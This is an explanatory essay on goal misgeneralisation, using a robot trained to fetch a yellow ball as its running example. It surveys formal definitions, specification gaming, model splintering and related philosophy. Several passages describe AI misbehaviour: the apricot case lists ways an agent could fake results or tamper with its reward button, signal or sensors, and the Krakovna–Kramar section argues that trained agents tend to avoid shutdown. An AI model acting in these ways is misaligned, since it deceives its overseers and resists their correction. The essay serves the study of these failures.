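# Teaching an agent a goal by example, and how it can learn the wrong one

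## What teaching a goal by example involves

The two broad ways to give a machine-learning system a goal are to write it as an explicit rule and to teach it by example. A teacher who works by example shows the system cases of success and relies on it to learn what they have in common. This is attractive when people can recognise success more easily than they can define it. However, a set of examples usually fits more than one goal. This can lead to what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a goal its teacher did not intend, behaves correctly throughout training, and then pursues the wrong goal just as skilfully in a new setting.

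Suppose a teacher wants a robot to learn the goal "pick up the yellow ball". The training rooms vary, with red cubes, blue balls, green cones and tables to steer round, but each has exactly one yellow object, a ball. After thousands of attempts, the robot goes to the yellow ball every time. The teacher then tries a new room, with a yellow cube near the door and a yellow ball at the far end. The robot steers round a table and picks up the cube. Its vision, steering and grip work as well as before. It has picked up a yellow object, and in every training room the only yellow object was the ball.

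### Labels, demonstrations and rewards

There are three usual ways of teaching such a robot by example, and each gives it different information. The first is to label situations, for instance by marking photographs "success" if the gripper holds the yellow ball and "failure" if it does not. Labels help a learner tell success from failure but don't show it how to succeed, so a second stage has to turn them into behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a two-stage scheme in which a system first learns a scoring rule from interaction with the user, and an agent then trains against that rule. Careful labelling does not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct, which could learn to predict either correct labels or the labels its human engineer would give. Both rules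 are optimal in training, but they give different answers on adversarial code that training did not include. The robot's equivalent might be an orange under a yellow lamp, which the teacher would mistake for a yellow ball.

The second way is to give demonstrations. The teacher uses a remote control to steer the robot to the ball and lift it, many times over. The learner then either copies the movements or tries to infer the demonstrator's goal, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. A demonstration gives much more information than a label about how to reach the goal, but it doesn't make the goal itself any clearer, since a person who wanted any yellow object would have made exactly the same trip.

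In the third method, reinforcement learning, the robot acts for itself and receives a reward when it succeeds. The reward shows that an attempt went well, but not which property of the outcome earned it. It also covers only the situations the robot reaches, so rooms without yellow cubes provide no information about yellow cubes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) note the well-known problem that the true reward can be impossible to identify from demonstrations, and show that a similar problem arises in reinforcement learning even though the agent receives the true reward directly.

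This applies beyond robots and balls. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) mention priming a self-driving car with images of pedestrians, training a tank detector on pictures of tanks and of empty forests, and instructing a language model with examples of helpful and harmless answers. They argue that in each case the data lack the detail to "nail down the real intended goal".

### The vocabulary, with the yellow ball

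The robot is an *agent*: a system that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its *policy* is its learned rule for choosing them, which assigns to each situation an action, or a probability to each possible action. A *reward function* gives each situation or action a score. For the yellow ball, the natural one, $R$, pays 1 when the robot first lifts a yellow ball and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ so as to raise the expected total

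$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. What the robot carries into the new room is the policy. The reward function shaped that policy during training and has no further effect on it unless training continues.

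A *feature* is a property of the situation that a learner can respond to, such as an object's colour, shape, size or distance. A *proxy* is a feature or goal that coincides with the intended goal in the training examples but may not elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) treat a goal as a reward function, and a proxy goal as one whose optimal behaviour is similar to that of the intended goal in most training situations but radically different in some novel ones. "Pick up the yellow object" is a proxy. If the teacher had always left the ball closer to the door than anything else, "pick up the nearest object" would be another.

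Let the proxy $R'$ give a reward of 1 for lifting any yellow object. In the training rooms, $R$ and $R'$ score everything the robot could do identically. In the new room, suppose the cube is 5 steps away and the ball 12, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under $R'$, the cube is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and the ball $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$, so the best policy takes the cube. Under $R$, the cube is worth nothing and the ball is still worth 0.28, so taking the cube is the wrong choice.

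The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples come from, together with how often each occurs. A situation is *out of distribution* if it is of a kind that training did not cover. A new room with another arrangement of red cubes, blue balls and one yellow ball is still in distribution, and the robot will do well there whichever goal it has learned. The room with the yellow cube is out of distribution because every yellow object in training was a ball.

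### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent achieves low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. Armstrong and colleagues put the same idea compactly. Write $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximises $R$. Then there is some $R'$ such that, in the training environments,

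$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R},$$

while in the new environments

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R}.$$

The awkward part is "appears to optimise". Any policy at all is optimal for some reward function, if only for one that pays for exactly the movements the policy makes, so a robot that bangs into walls could count as a competent pursuer of wall-banging. Langosco and colleagues deal with this by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, meaning the sequence of situations and actions that the policy produces. On the first, the trajectory came from an agent with some objective; on the second, from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing in particular. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, $A(\tau)$ for the agent and $D(\tau)$ for the device:

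$$A(\tau) = \sum_R P(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad D(\tau) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(\tau \mid d).$$

Here $P(R)$ and $P(d)$ are the prior probabilities of an objective $R$ and a device $d$, and the agent likelihood $P(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with objective $R$ would produce $\tau$. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $A(\tau)$ exceeds $D(\tau)$ on average. The robot meets this definition because a direct run round the table to the yellow cube is likely for something that aims at yellow objects and unlikely for a rule drawn more or less at random. This result depends heavily on the prior, which has to make "yellow object" a more plausible objective than "these exact movements". The paper validates the definition in a small grid world, but acknowledges that one natural choice of the agent likelihood requires training an agent for each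 candidate objective, which is usually intractable.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, with or without rewards. A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if people can tune it to do the task well there in little time compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if one can view what it does, without further tuning, as performing well at that goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires that, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

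The two definitions mostly agree, but they differ in some cases. Suppose the yellow ball is on a shelf above the robot's reach and the cube is on the floor. The robot fetches the cube, gets no reward and looks thoroughly goal-directed, which is enough to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability, because no quick tuning would get the robot to the ball. Their definition seems closer to what a teacher cares about, which is cases where the agent could have done the right thing. But it relies on the vague phrase "quickly tune", and they call their account of capability provisional.

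Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for an agent to learn the wrong goal. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but much less, or not at all, in the new environment. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, though meeting them does not guarantee that the agent learns the proxy.

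### How it differs from incompetence and from a faulty reward

A robot that bumps into the walls of the new room, or freezes in front of the cube, has a capability failure. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, with an expert partner showing the way. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept its view normal but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles skilfully and followed its partner, collecting penalties. It ended with a large negative score, far worse than the 0 or 1 that an agent usually gets by doing nothing or moving at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that Paul Christiano had already distinguished in 2018 between "benign" failures of generalisation,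 where the agent stops behaving capably, and "malign" ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective.

Specification gaming is a different fault, in which the agent does well on a reward that someone defined wrongly. Krakovna (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the laboratory DeepMind, describes it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the post's examples, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. In the yellow-ball example, the same fault would occur if the reward function counted yellow pixels in the gripper's camera, because it would reward the robot for fetching the cube.

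Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts the possibilities by applying the original reward function to the new environment. With the robot as the agent, they come out like this:

| What the robot does in the new room | What its reward function would pay | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps into walls and lifts nothing | 0 | Capability failure |
| Fetches the yellow ball | 1 | Intended behaviour |
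| Fetches the yellow cube | 1, because it pays for anything yellow | Specification gaming |
| Fetches the yellow cube | 0, because it pays only for yellow balls | Goal misgeneralisation |

### Armstrong's objection

The last two rows describe the same behaviour, and Stuart Armstrong, who is first author on the CoinRun paper, doubts that they are two problems. He thinks that in both misgeneralisation and misspecification, the designer has an implicit understanding of the goal and has not communicated it to the system. He calls both instances of model splintering, where the features that a goal relies on break down in a new situation. For the teacher, who knew all along that cubes do not count, writing a careless reward function and never including a yellow cube are the same failure to communicate this.

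This view has more merit than the table suggests. The table works only if there is a definite answer to how much reward the reward function would have given for the cube. There is one if the reward came from a line of code, but if the teacher pressed a button after each attempt, the answer depends on what she would have done in a situation that never came up, and that hypothetical press had no influence on the policy. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* acknowledges that the distinction blurs when the environment changes greatly, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward function.

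Faulty feedback and misgeneralisation are also hard to tell apart in practice. Shah and colleagues offer the language model InstructGPT as a possible case of misgeneralisation. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative even when the answer was harmful. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The two faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a goal that its designers specify imperfectly and that then also generalises badly.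 Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the sources of misaligned behaviour into incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition from other causes, such as the learner's own biases. It adds that the two may not be clearly separable, and attributes chatbots' tendency to agree with their users to both.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that the line between inner and outer misalignment depends on how one divides responsibility between the reward function and the training process. Nobody expects to have to tell a narrow system not to kidnap people, so if one kidnapped someone, the training process would seem to be to blame. If a general system did it, the lack of a rule against kidnapping would look like a gap in the specification.

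Despite these objections, keeping the two apart is useful in practice. It helps to look only at the feedback the agent actually received, and not at hypothetical rewards. If the robot earned points for lifting yellow cushions, the teacher should correct the reward. If every point went to a yellow ball, there is nothing to correct, and a teacher who believed that all such failures were bad specifications could audit the reward function for months without finding anything. She needs to train the robot in different rooms, or use a learner that tends to generalise differently. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests making this test a matter of degree, based on how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If a few easily corrected data points were responsible, the fault lay in the rewards.

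So Armstrong seems right about where the problem starts, but the distinction is still useful for deciding what to repair. The repairs also depend on each other. Shah and colleagues advise securing a good scoring function before tackling misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training in situations where goal and proxy conflict, which requires them to assume that the reward is reliable there. They acknowledge that it may not be in such corner cases. If a teacher adds a room with a yellow cube but the scoring rule counts yellow pixels, the robot will only learn more firmly to fetch cubes.

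## Why examples do not settle which goal is meant

The robot that fetched the yellow cube had learned from thousands of examples, all correct, but they did not settle which goal was meant. The number of goals that fit the examples is a measure of how much they left unsettled.

### Counting the rules that fit

In a stricter version of the training rooms, the target is always yellow, a ball, on the left and nearest to the robot. No other object has any of these four attributes, so the others are things like red cubes and green cones, all farther away on the right. The robot needs a rule that accepts every target and rejects every other object.

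Suppose the agent considers only rules that require one or more of the four attributes. Each attribute is either required or not, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations, but the one that requires nothing is wrong because it accepts every object. The other 15 include "yellow", "nearest", "yellow ball", "ball on the left" and the rule that requires all four attributes. They all fit the examples perfectly, because the targets have every attribute and the other objects have none.

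Suppose the robot is now in a room with a yellow cube close by on the left and a yellow ball far away on the right. Six of the 15 rules accept only the cube. Two rules, "ball" and the intended "yellow ball", accept only the ball. The rule "yellow" accepts both. The remaining six accept neither, because they require a ball that is also on the left or nearest, so a robot with one of those rules would find nothing to fetch.

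These 15 rules are a small fraction of the rules that fit the training rooms. Another rule that fits accepts balls on the left and yellow things on the right. Four attributes make 16 possible kinds of object, and a rule assigns yes or no to each kind. Training fixes two of these answers, yes for the kind with all four attributes and no for the kind with none. The other 14 can each be yes or no, so $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ of the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules fit every example.

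Exactly half of the 16,384 surviving rules accept the yellow cube in the new room, and half reject it. The same is true of any other kind of object left out of training. If all these rules were equally likely, the examples would give no information about new kinds of object. When a real robot heads straight for the cube, the reason is the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well.

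A thousand more rooms of the same kind would only repeat the same two answers, so all 16,384 rules would still fit. The teacher can eliminate rules only by labelling a new kind of object, and each new kind halves the number of rules left.

Testing the robot in new rooms of the same kind does not help either, although this is the usual check on a trained system. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* retells an old, unverified story in which US Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on another 100. In the usual telling, the network passed the test but turned out to be useless, because the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. Whether or not the story is true, a cloud detector would pass such a test as easily as a tank detector, because the test photographs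 share the accidental pattern of the training photographs.

The number of rules that fit the examples grows quickly with the number of attributes. If $k$ attributes always go together, $2^k - 1$ simple rules and $2^{2^k - 2}$ yes-or-no rules fit. For ten attributes, there are 1,023 simple rules, and the number of yes-or-no rules has 308 digits. Real data contain far more than ten attributes. In episode *18* of the podcast AXRP (2022), Stuart Armstrong describes images in which people see two features, an upper digit and a lower one, although any curve of any digit could also be used to sort them.

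Features that never vary in training also add to the count. If every object the robot ever saw was indoors, then each of the 15 simple rules has a second version that adds "and indoors", and the number of yes-or-no rules rises from 16,384 to $2^{30}$, more than a billion. In a higher-stakes example from Armstrong, an AI learns to tell happy humans from sad ones, and later replaces the humans with humanoid robots. Everyone in its training data, happy or sad, was human, so nothing in the data ruled this out. He makes the same point about demonstrations with an automatic car that learns from recorded trips to the airport. If all the passengers arrived alive and the car was always yellow, nothing in the recordings marks the passengers' survival as more important than the car's colour.

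The exact figures matter little, because they depend on which attributes we list and because most of the 16,384 rules are too contrived for any practical learner to end up with. Regardless of the list, several sensible rules still fit the examples, including "yellow" and "nearest", and repeating the examples never reduces their number.

### Grue and gavagai

Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone trained a robot. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald that people examine before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the first statement implies that the remaining emeralds are blue, and the second implies that they are green. In *Word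 and Object* (1960), Willard Van Orman Quine describes a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life.

Quine's case is harder than the robot's because more examples would not resolve it. A yellow cube would separate "yellow" from "yellow ball", but anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts, no matter how many rabbits they point at. An agent taught by example could also learn the goal of satisfying the label itself, which more examples cannot rule out because it fits all of them.

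### Two formal versions

The counting argument uses rules that accept or reject objects, but a trained agent chooses actions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, carry the argument over to reward functions. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the situations that the agent visits in training, and let $a(s)$ be the action that the trained agent takes in situation $s$. The *training-compatible goal set* is

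$$G_T = \{\theta : a(s) \text{ has the highest expected reward under } \theta \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}}\},$$

where $\theta$ is a list of rewards, one for each situation. It contains every goal that would have made the agent's training behaviour optimal. For the yellow-ball robot it contains the intended reward, a reward for any yellow object and a reward for the nearest object. Krakovna and Kramar's own example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin always sits at the end of the level during training. Rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end are both in the set.

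They then argue that one can shuffle the rewards of situations outside $S_{\text{train}}$ without leaving the set, since those rewards never affected training. This holds only if the agent could not have reached those situations from the training ones. Suppose a training room contains a cupboard that the robot never opened. A huge reward for what is inside would make opening the cupboard the best action in that room, so a reward function that includes it does not fit the robot's behaviour.

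Krakovna and Kramar further assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from $G_T$, and they derive a prediction about an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Any goal in the set that favours shutting down can be altered by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other new situation to which the agent can return repeatedly. Both goals are equally consistent with training. The agent would collect the shutdown reward once but the other reward many times, so if it gives enough weight to the future, the altered goal favours carrying on. If nine such situations are available for the swap, at least nine goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutdown, so an agent with a randomly drawn goal avoids shutdown at least nine times in ten.

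The random draw is the weak point, and Krakovna and Kramar themselves call it a simplifying assumption. It makes all 16,384 rules equally likely. A robot that drew its rule this way would in effect toss a coin for each new kind of object, and would probably not seem to have a goal at all. A learner that strongly prefers simple goals could end up with almost any goal in the set, including one that favours shutdown. So the definition of $G_T$ is useful for describing what training leaves open, but we can infer little about any particular learner from the nine-in-ten figure.

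Lemma 1 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that a training strategy (the choice of data, objective and algorithm) may produce an agent that misgeneralises its goal if three conditions hold. The lemma does not give a probability for this. First, the training environment must be *ambiguous* between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$, meaning that both have exactly the same optimal policies in every training distribution. Second, the two objectives must *diverge substantially*, meaning that in some other distribution every optimal policy for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. Third, the strategy must be able to produce any agent that behaves optimally in training.

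The proof starts with an agent that behaves optimally for $\tilde U$ everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, the agent's behaviour in training is also optimal for $U$. The strategy may produce any agent that behaves optimally for $U$ in training, so it may produce this one. In the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent pursues $\tilde U$ competently and does very badly by $U$. If $U$ is "yellow ball" and $\tilde U$ is "yellow object", that distribution is the room with the cube.

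Once the third condition is granted, the conclusion almost follows from the definitions, so the lemma is most useful for showing which conditions a teacher might avoid. She can remove the ambiguity with different examples, or use a training method that does not treat all optimal agents alike, for instance because it favours simpler goals or examines the agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The second option also requires her to know something about which agent the method will produce, because the paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it may produce either. Even if a learner reliably prefers "yellow ball", the lemma still applies until the teacher has some evidence of that preference.

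### The rival that always fits

Yellow cubes would reveal that a robot had learned "yellow", but no labelled example can reveal that it has learned "do whatever earns the label 'success'". The training data record the label, so a rule that tracks the label always agrees with the data. If the teacher finds a mistake and corrects it, the rule fits the corrected label equally well. Every labelling error, by contrast, counts as evidence against the intended goal.

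Arbital's *Environmental goals* explains the problem with an apricot. The designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed of the room and a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. As long as the observer presses the button exactly when a real apricot is there, learning to get the reward and learning to put out apricots come to the same thing. A more capable agent could separate them in four ways:

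- It could make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer.
- It could take control of the button.
- It could change how a press of the button affects the signal it receives.
- It could take control of the signal directly.

Arbital also sketches an untested toy problem that shows why training would not reveal the difference. Let $E_1$ stand for the apricot on the plate and $E_2, \dots, E_n$ for other facts about the environment. At first the designers restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions, in which $E_{m+1}, \dots, E_n$ stay at zero and the reward equals $E_1$. Later the range widens, the agent can change those other facts, and some of the changes produce the reward more easily than apricots do. Arbital expects an agent trained by current methods to make apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier route in the second. Adding a second sensor to detect tampering would only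 postpone the problem, because an agent whose range of actions kept growing would eventually be able to tamper with that sensor too.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes the comparison between truth and label in two theorems about agents that answer questions and an evaluator who marks the answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent has learned to give the answers the evaluator will approve, even where it has better information. Suppose some of the robot's training rooms have the yellow lamp that makes an orange look like a yellow ball to the teacher. A robot that leaves the oranges alone loses reward, so training pushes it away from the intended goal. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them and its best policy is still to answer truthfully.

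The other theorem covers cases like the code-judging agent, where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Lemma 1 then applies, so the agent may learn to answer as the evaluator would. With perfect labels, failure is no longer certain, but labels alone cannot rule it out.

One response is to try to specify the cause of a sensor reading instead of the reading itself. Arbital suggests assuming that the environment has the structure of a known kind of causal model, then finding a training method that identifies the apricot as one particular hidden cause of what the camera shows. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies a simpler version of this problem. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. Given a system that predicts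 sensor readings in this world, ARC proposes searching the system for the reason why certain readings go together, in the hope that the reason will be the glider. ARC uses the Game of Life because it is much simpler than real physics, but expects the same approach to work for identifying a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

### Smiling faces and happy people

The best-known argument of this kind is a reply to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that their goals be based on this. In *Magical Categories* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Every training picture would fit that goal as well as the goal of human happiness.

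Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person. This is very likely true, but it does not answer the objection. The machine could know that the smileys are not people and still have the goal of producing them, because training rewarded something that smileys also satisfy. Understanding what the teacher meant gives the learner the intended goal as one candidate, but something else has to make the learner choose it. The tiny smiley is probably not the most likely mistake, however. A system that aims to satisfy human raters would produce whatever they find convincing, and they would reject a microscopic drawing.

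On AXRP, Armstrong discusses a version in which an AI is trained on videos of happy people, with videos of sad people as examples of low reward. The standard fear is that it will fill the universe with videos of happy people. Armstrong calls this reading of the goal wireheaded because it aims at the reward signal instead of what the signal stands for. He concedes that it is always the best explanation of the training data, since "it fits perfectly", but he conjectures that the reading people want is nearly as good. An AI with a good model of the world would already have a concept of human beings who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, and the data would be much easier to fit to that concept than to stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons.

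If that is right, then once the designers ruled out the wireheaded reading, which Armstrong thinks would be fairly easy, the next candidate would be roughly the intended one. They could define human happiness by pointing at happy humans instead of writing a very complicated definition. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but has not proved it.

The conjecture's weaker claim, that "real people being happy" ranks far above random alternatives, seems right. Happy people are part of the reason the videos look as they do, and a learner with a decent model of the world would very likely notice this, whereas the moons of Jupiter have nothing to do with the videos. But the plan depends on a stronger claim, that "real people being happy" comes next once the wireheaded reading is ruled out. This is much more doubtful, because many other readings lie between the two. A person's happiness affects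 her expression, which affects the video, which a rater watches and labels. "People who look happy" and "videos that a rater would call happy" are also sensible readings, and both are closer to the label in this chain than real happiness is.

In a chain like this, a link nearer to the label never predicts it less well than one farther away, provided that the learner makes the best use of each. Real happiness is at the far end. Suppose that a rater labels 1,000 videos by how the people in them look, and that 30 show miserable people who are acting happy or the reverse. "People who look happy" predicts all 1,000 labels, and "people who are happy" predicts 970. Suppose also that the learner starts with a preference for simple hypotheses, such that each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability. If the happiness hypothesis allows for an error rate of 3%, its 30 misses cost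 it

$$-\log_2\!\left(0.97^{970} \times 0.03^{30}\right) \approx 194 \text{ bits}.$$

The description of the intended goal would have to be 194 bits shorter than that of "people who look happy" for the two goals to tie. With 10,000 videos of the same sort, it would have to be about 1,944 bits shorter. More examples of the same kind made no difference in the yellow-ball rooms, but here they widen the gap, because each actor is slight evidence against the intended goal.

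This calculation does not refute Armstrong's conjecture. A careful teacher could leave out the actors, and then all the readings would fit the data equally well and the learner would choose between them by simplicity. "Happy" may well be a simpler concept than "looks happy on video to a rater", which includes more things. But the conjecture would then depend on which concepts are simple for a given learner, and fit to the data would not support it.

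Ruling out the wireheaded reading may also be harder than it sounds. Armstrong suggests treating a reading as less likely if it fits the labels suspiciously well. But the teacher made no mistakes in the yellow-ball rooms, so the intended goal also fits perfectly and would be treated as less likely too. The method works best when the labels contain errors that a proxy reproduces and the intended goal does not.

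Armstrong limits the hopeful case to an AI that does not change the world too much. The limit matters because a more powerful AI can bring about more kinds of situation, most of them unlike anything in the videos, and the competing readings can differ more in those situations. He considers the question more experimental than theoretical, and expects that the less well this kind of pointing works, the more training data designers will need to supply.

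### Model splintering

In the cases so far, the intended goal had a definite meaning in the new situation, even if the examples failed to convey it. For instance, the teacher knows that a yellow cube is not a ball. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* builds this in by assuming that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. The paper lists this as one of its limitations, since an advanced agent might have quite different concepts.

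When that assumption fails, the result is model splintering, which Armstrong thinks underlies both misspecification and misgeneralisation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, calls the problem ubiquitous. The remedy it describes is concept extrapolation, the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from the context that defined it and extend it safely to a more general one. On AXRP, Armstrong gives examples from physics. The concept of energy changed but survived when relativity arrived, and it has one obvious successor. The old idea of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold, and an agent whose goal was defined in terms of the old idea would have to choose between them.

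Armstrong's formal version treats a model as three things: a set of features $F$, a set of environments $E$ in which the model is valid, and a probability distribution $Q$ that connects the features, so that knowing some of them tells one about the others. A finer model replaces the old one if it covers the same environments at least as well. It may distinguish cases that the old model lumped together, so there is a map $q$ that takes each finer description back to the coarser one by forgetting the extra detail. A reward function $R$ on the old model then needs a version $R^*$ on the new one that agrees with it wherever the old model applied:

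$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)).$$

The equation lets $R^*$ take any value in environments that the old model did not cover, just as the yellow-ball examples left 14 of the 16 answers undetermined.

His main illustration borrows two invented objects from Yudkowsky. Rubes are red cubes, smooth, dark and full of palladium. Bleggs are blue eggs, furred, luminous and full of vanadium. Suppose that an agent starts with a crude model and a reward for each red object, and then learns to notice shape and luminosity as well. Within the original collection, where every object is a typical rube or a typical blegg, it could replace "red" with "smooth", "cube" or "dark", or with any weighted mixture

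$$R^* = \alpha\,\text{red} + \beta\,\text{smooth} + \gamma\,\text{cube} + \delta\,\text{dark}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma + \delta = 1.$$

There are infinitely many of these, and some are perverse. With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = \delta = \tfrac12$ and $\alpha = -1$, the agent loses a point for redness but still scores every rube as 1 and every blegg as 0. Even these weights do no harm as long as the features always occur together. If the agent sees only that an object is red, it can infer that the object is also a smooth, dark cube and score it correctly.

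Learning about new features alone therefore does not splinter a goal. The problem arises when the agent encounters an object such as a furry red cube. A reward for red objects counts it, but a reward for smooth objects does not, and nothing in the original collection favours either reward. Armstrong says the new model splinters the reward when the reward has several natural extensions that conflict.

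This definition depends heavily on the word "natural". Without it, "red objects, except for this particular one" would also be an extension of "red objects", and every new object would splinter every goal. This is the same problem as Goodman's grue. Armstrong requires a natural extension to be simple to define, and admits that his terms are loose. So anyone who wants to detect splintering must first decide which concepts count as simple, and the examples could not settle that. On AXRP he adds that he isn't sure the formalism is the right one. It is so general that one can easily construct toy cases where extending a concept succeeds and others where it fails.

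The formalism yields a practical rule that each time an agent's model changes, the agent should check its goal against the original training examples, not against its most recent understanding of the goal. Suppose an agent notices only colour, both during training and after it moves into the wider world, and later learns to perceive shape. At each step its goal has one obvious extension, and it ends up counting red things. But if it compares its latest model directly with the training examples, it finds that "count the cubes" fits them just as well.

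Armstrong's other case starts from a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander. A robot with a camera and a laser moves forward, scans the scene and fires at any area whose blue component passes a threshold. People naturally call it a blue-minimising robot. But if someone puts colour-reversing glasses on it or sets up a holographic projector, it no longer reduces the amount of blue in the world, and it doesn't try to adjust. Alexander concludes that the robot never had the goal of minimising blue and merely executes its program.

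Armstrong changes the story so that the robot learns from rewards for destroying blue objects. These turn out to be cancer cells dyed blue, though some healthy cells are also blue, some cancer cells are not, and some of the dye floats free. The reward also falls when the robot fires too much. "Destroy blue things", "destroy blue cells" and "destroy cancer cells" are interchangeable at first, but the robot can distinguish them as it learns more about the body. It infers that its reward is probably a rough proxy for destroying cancer cells, becomes cautious and asks its programmers which goal they meant. Armstrong stresses that an ordinary reinforcement learner would not do this unless somebody designed it to, and by default would keep firing at whatever had earned it rewards.

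### Does anything splinter when a classifier meets a white cat?

Armstrong applies the idea of splintering to ordinary failures out of distribution as well as to changes in an agent's concepts. One commenter objected with the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. All the training cats are black and all the dogs are white, so it learns to go by colour. When it is shown white cats and black dogs, the classifier is out of distribution, but its model has not changed. It still has the same inputs, outputs and probabilities connecting them. On this view, splintering is a change that a learning system makes to itself, so being shown unfamiliar inputs does not count.

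Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation may apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. Someone worried about white cats can control which pictures the classifier receives or add a detector for unfamiliar ones, but a system that revises its own concepts needs safeguards built into the way it learns. They agreed that the available responses are much the same once the system is in trouble, and Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what an agent could do for itself when it suspects it is out of distribution.

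The commenter seems right about the classifier. Armstrong could have replied that his definition of a model includes the environments in which it is valid, so admitting white cats changes the model even though its features stay the same. But then every new situation changes the model, and "splintering" means little more than "out of distribution". On AXRP he more or less accepts this, placing all such cases on a continuum from a car in a new colour to a complete change in one's picture of reality.

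The yellow-ball robot is close to the car on this continuum. Both the robot and its teacher could already tell cubes from balls, and the teacher would have answered immediately if asked about the yellow cube. Towards the other end of the continuum, asking her may not be enough. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves undefined. More feedback can settle the first kind. With the second, the teacher doesn't have an answer yet, so she and the agent would have to work out how to extend the goal.

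## What trained agents did when goal and proxy came apart

Until 2021, the idea that an agent could skilfully pursue the wrong goal rested mostly on thought experiments. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues reported what they describe as the first explicit demonstrations of it in trained agents. They called it an objective robustness failure, then renamed it goal misgeneralisation in a later version of the same work, the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues.

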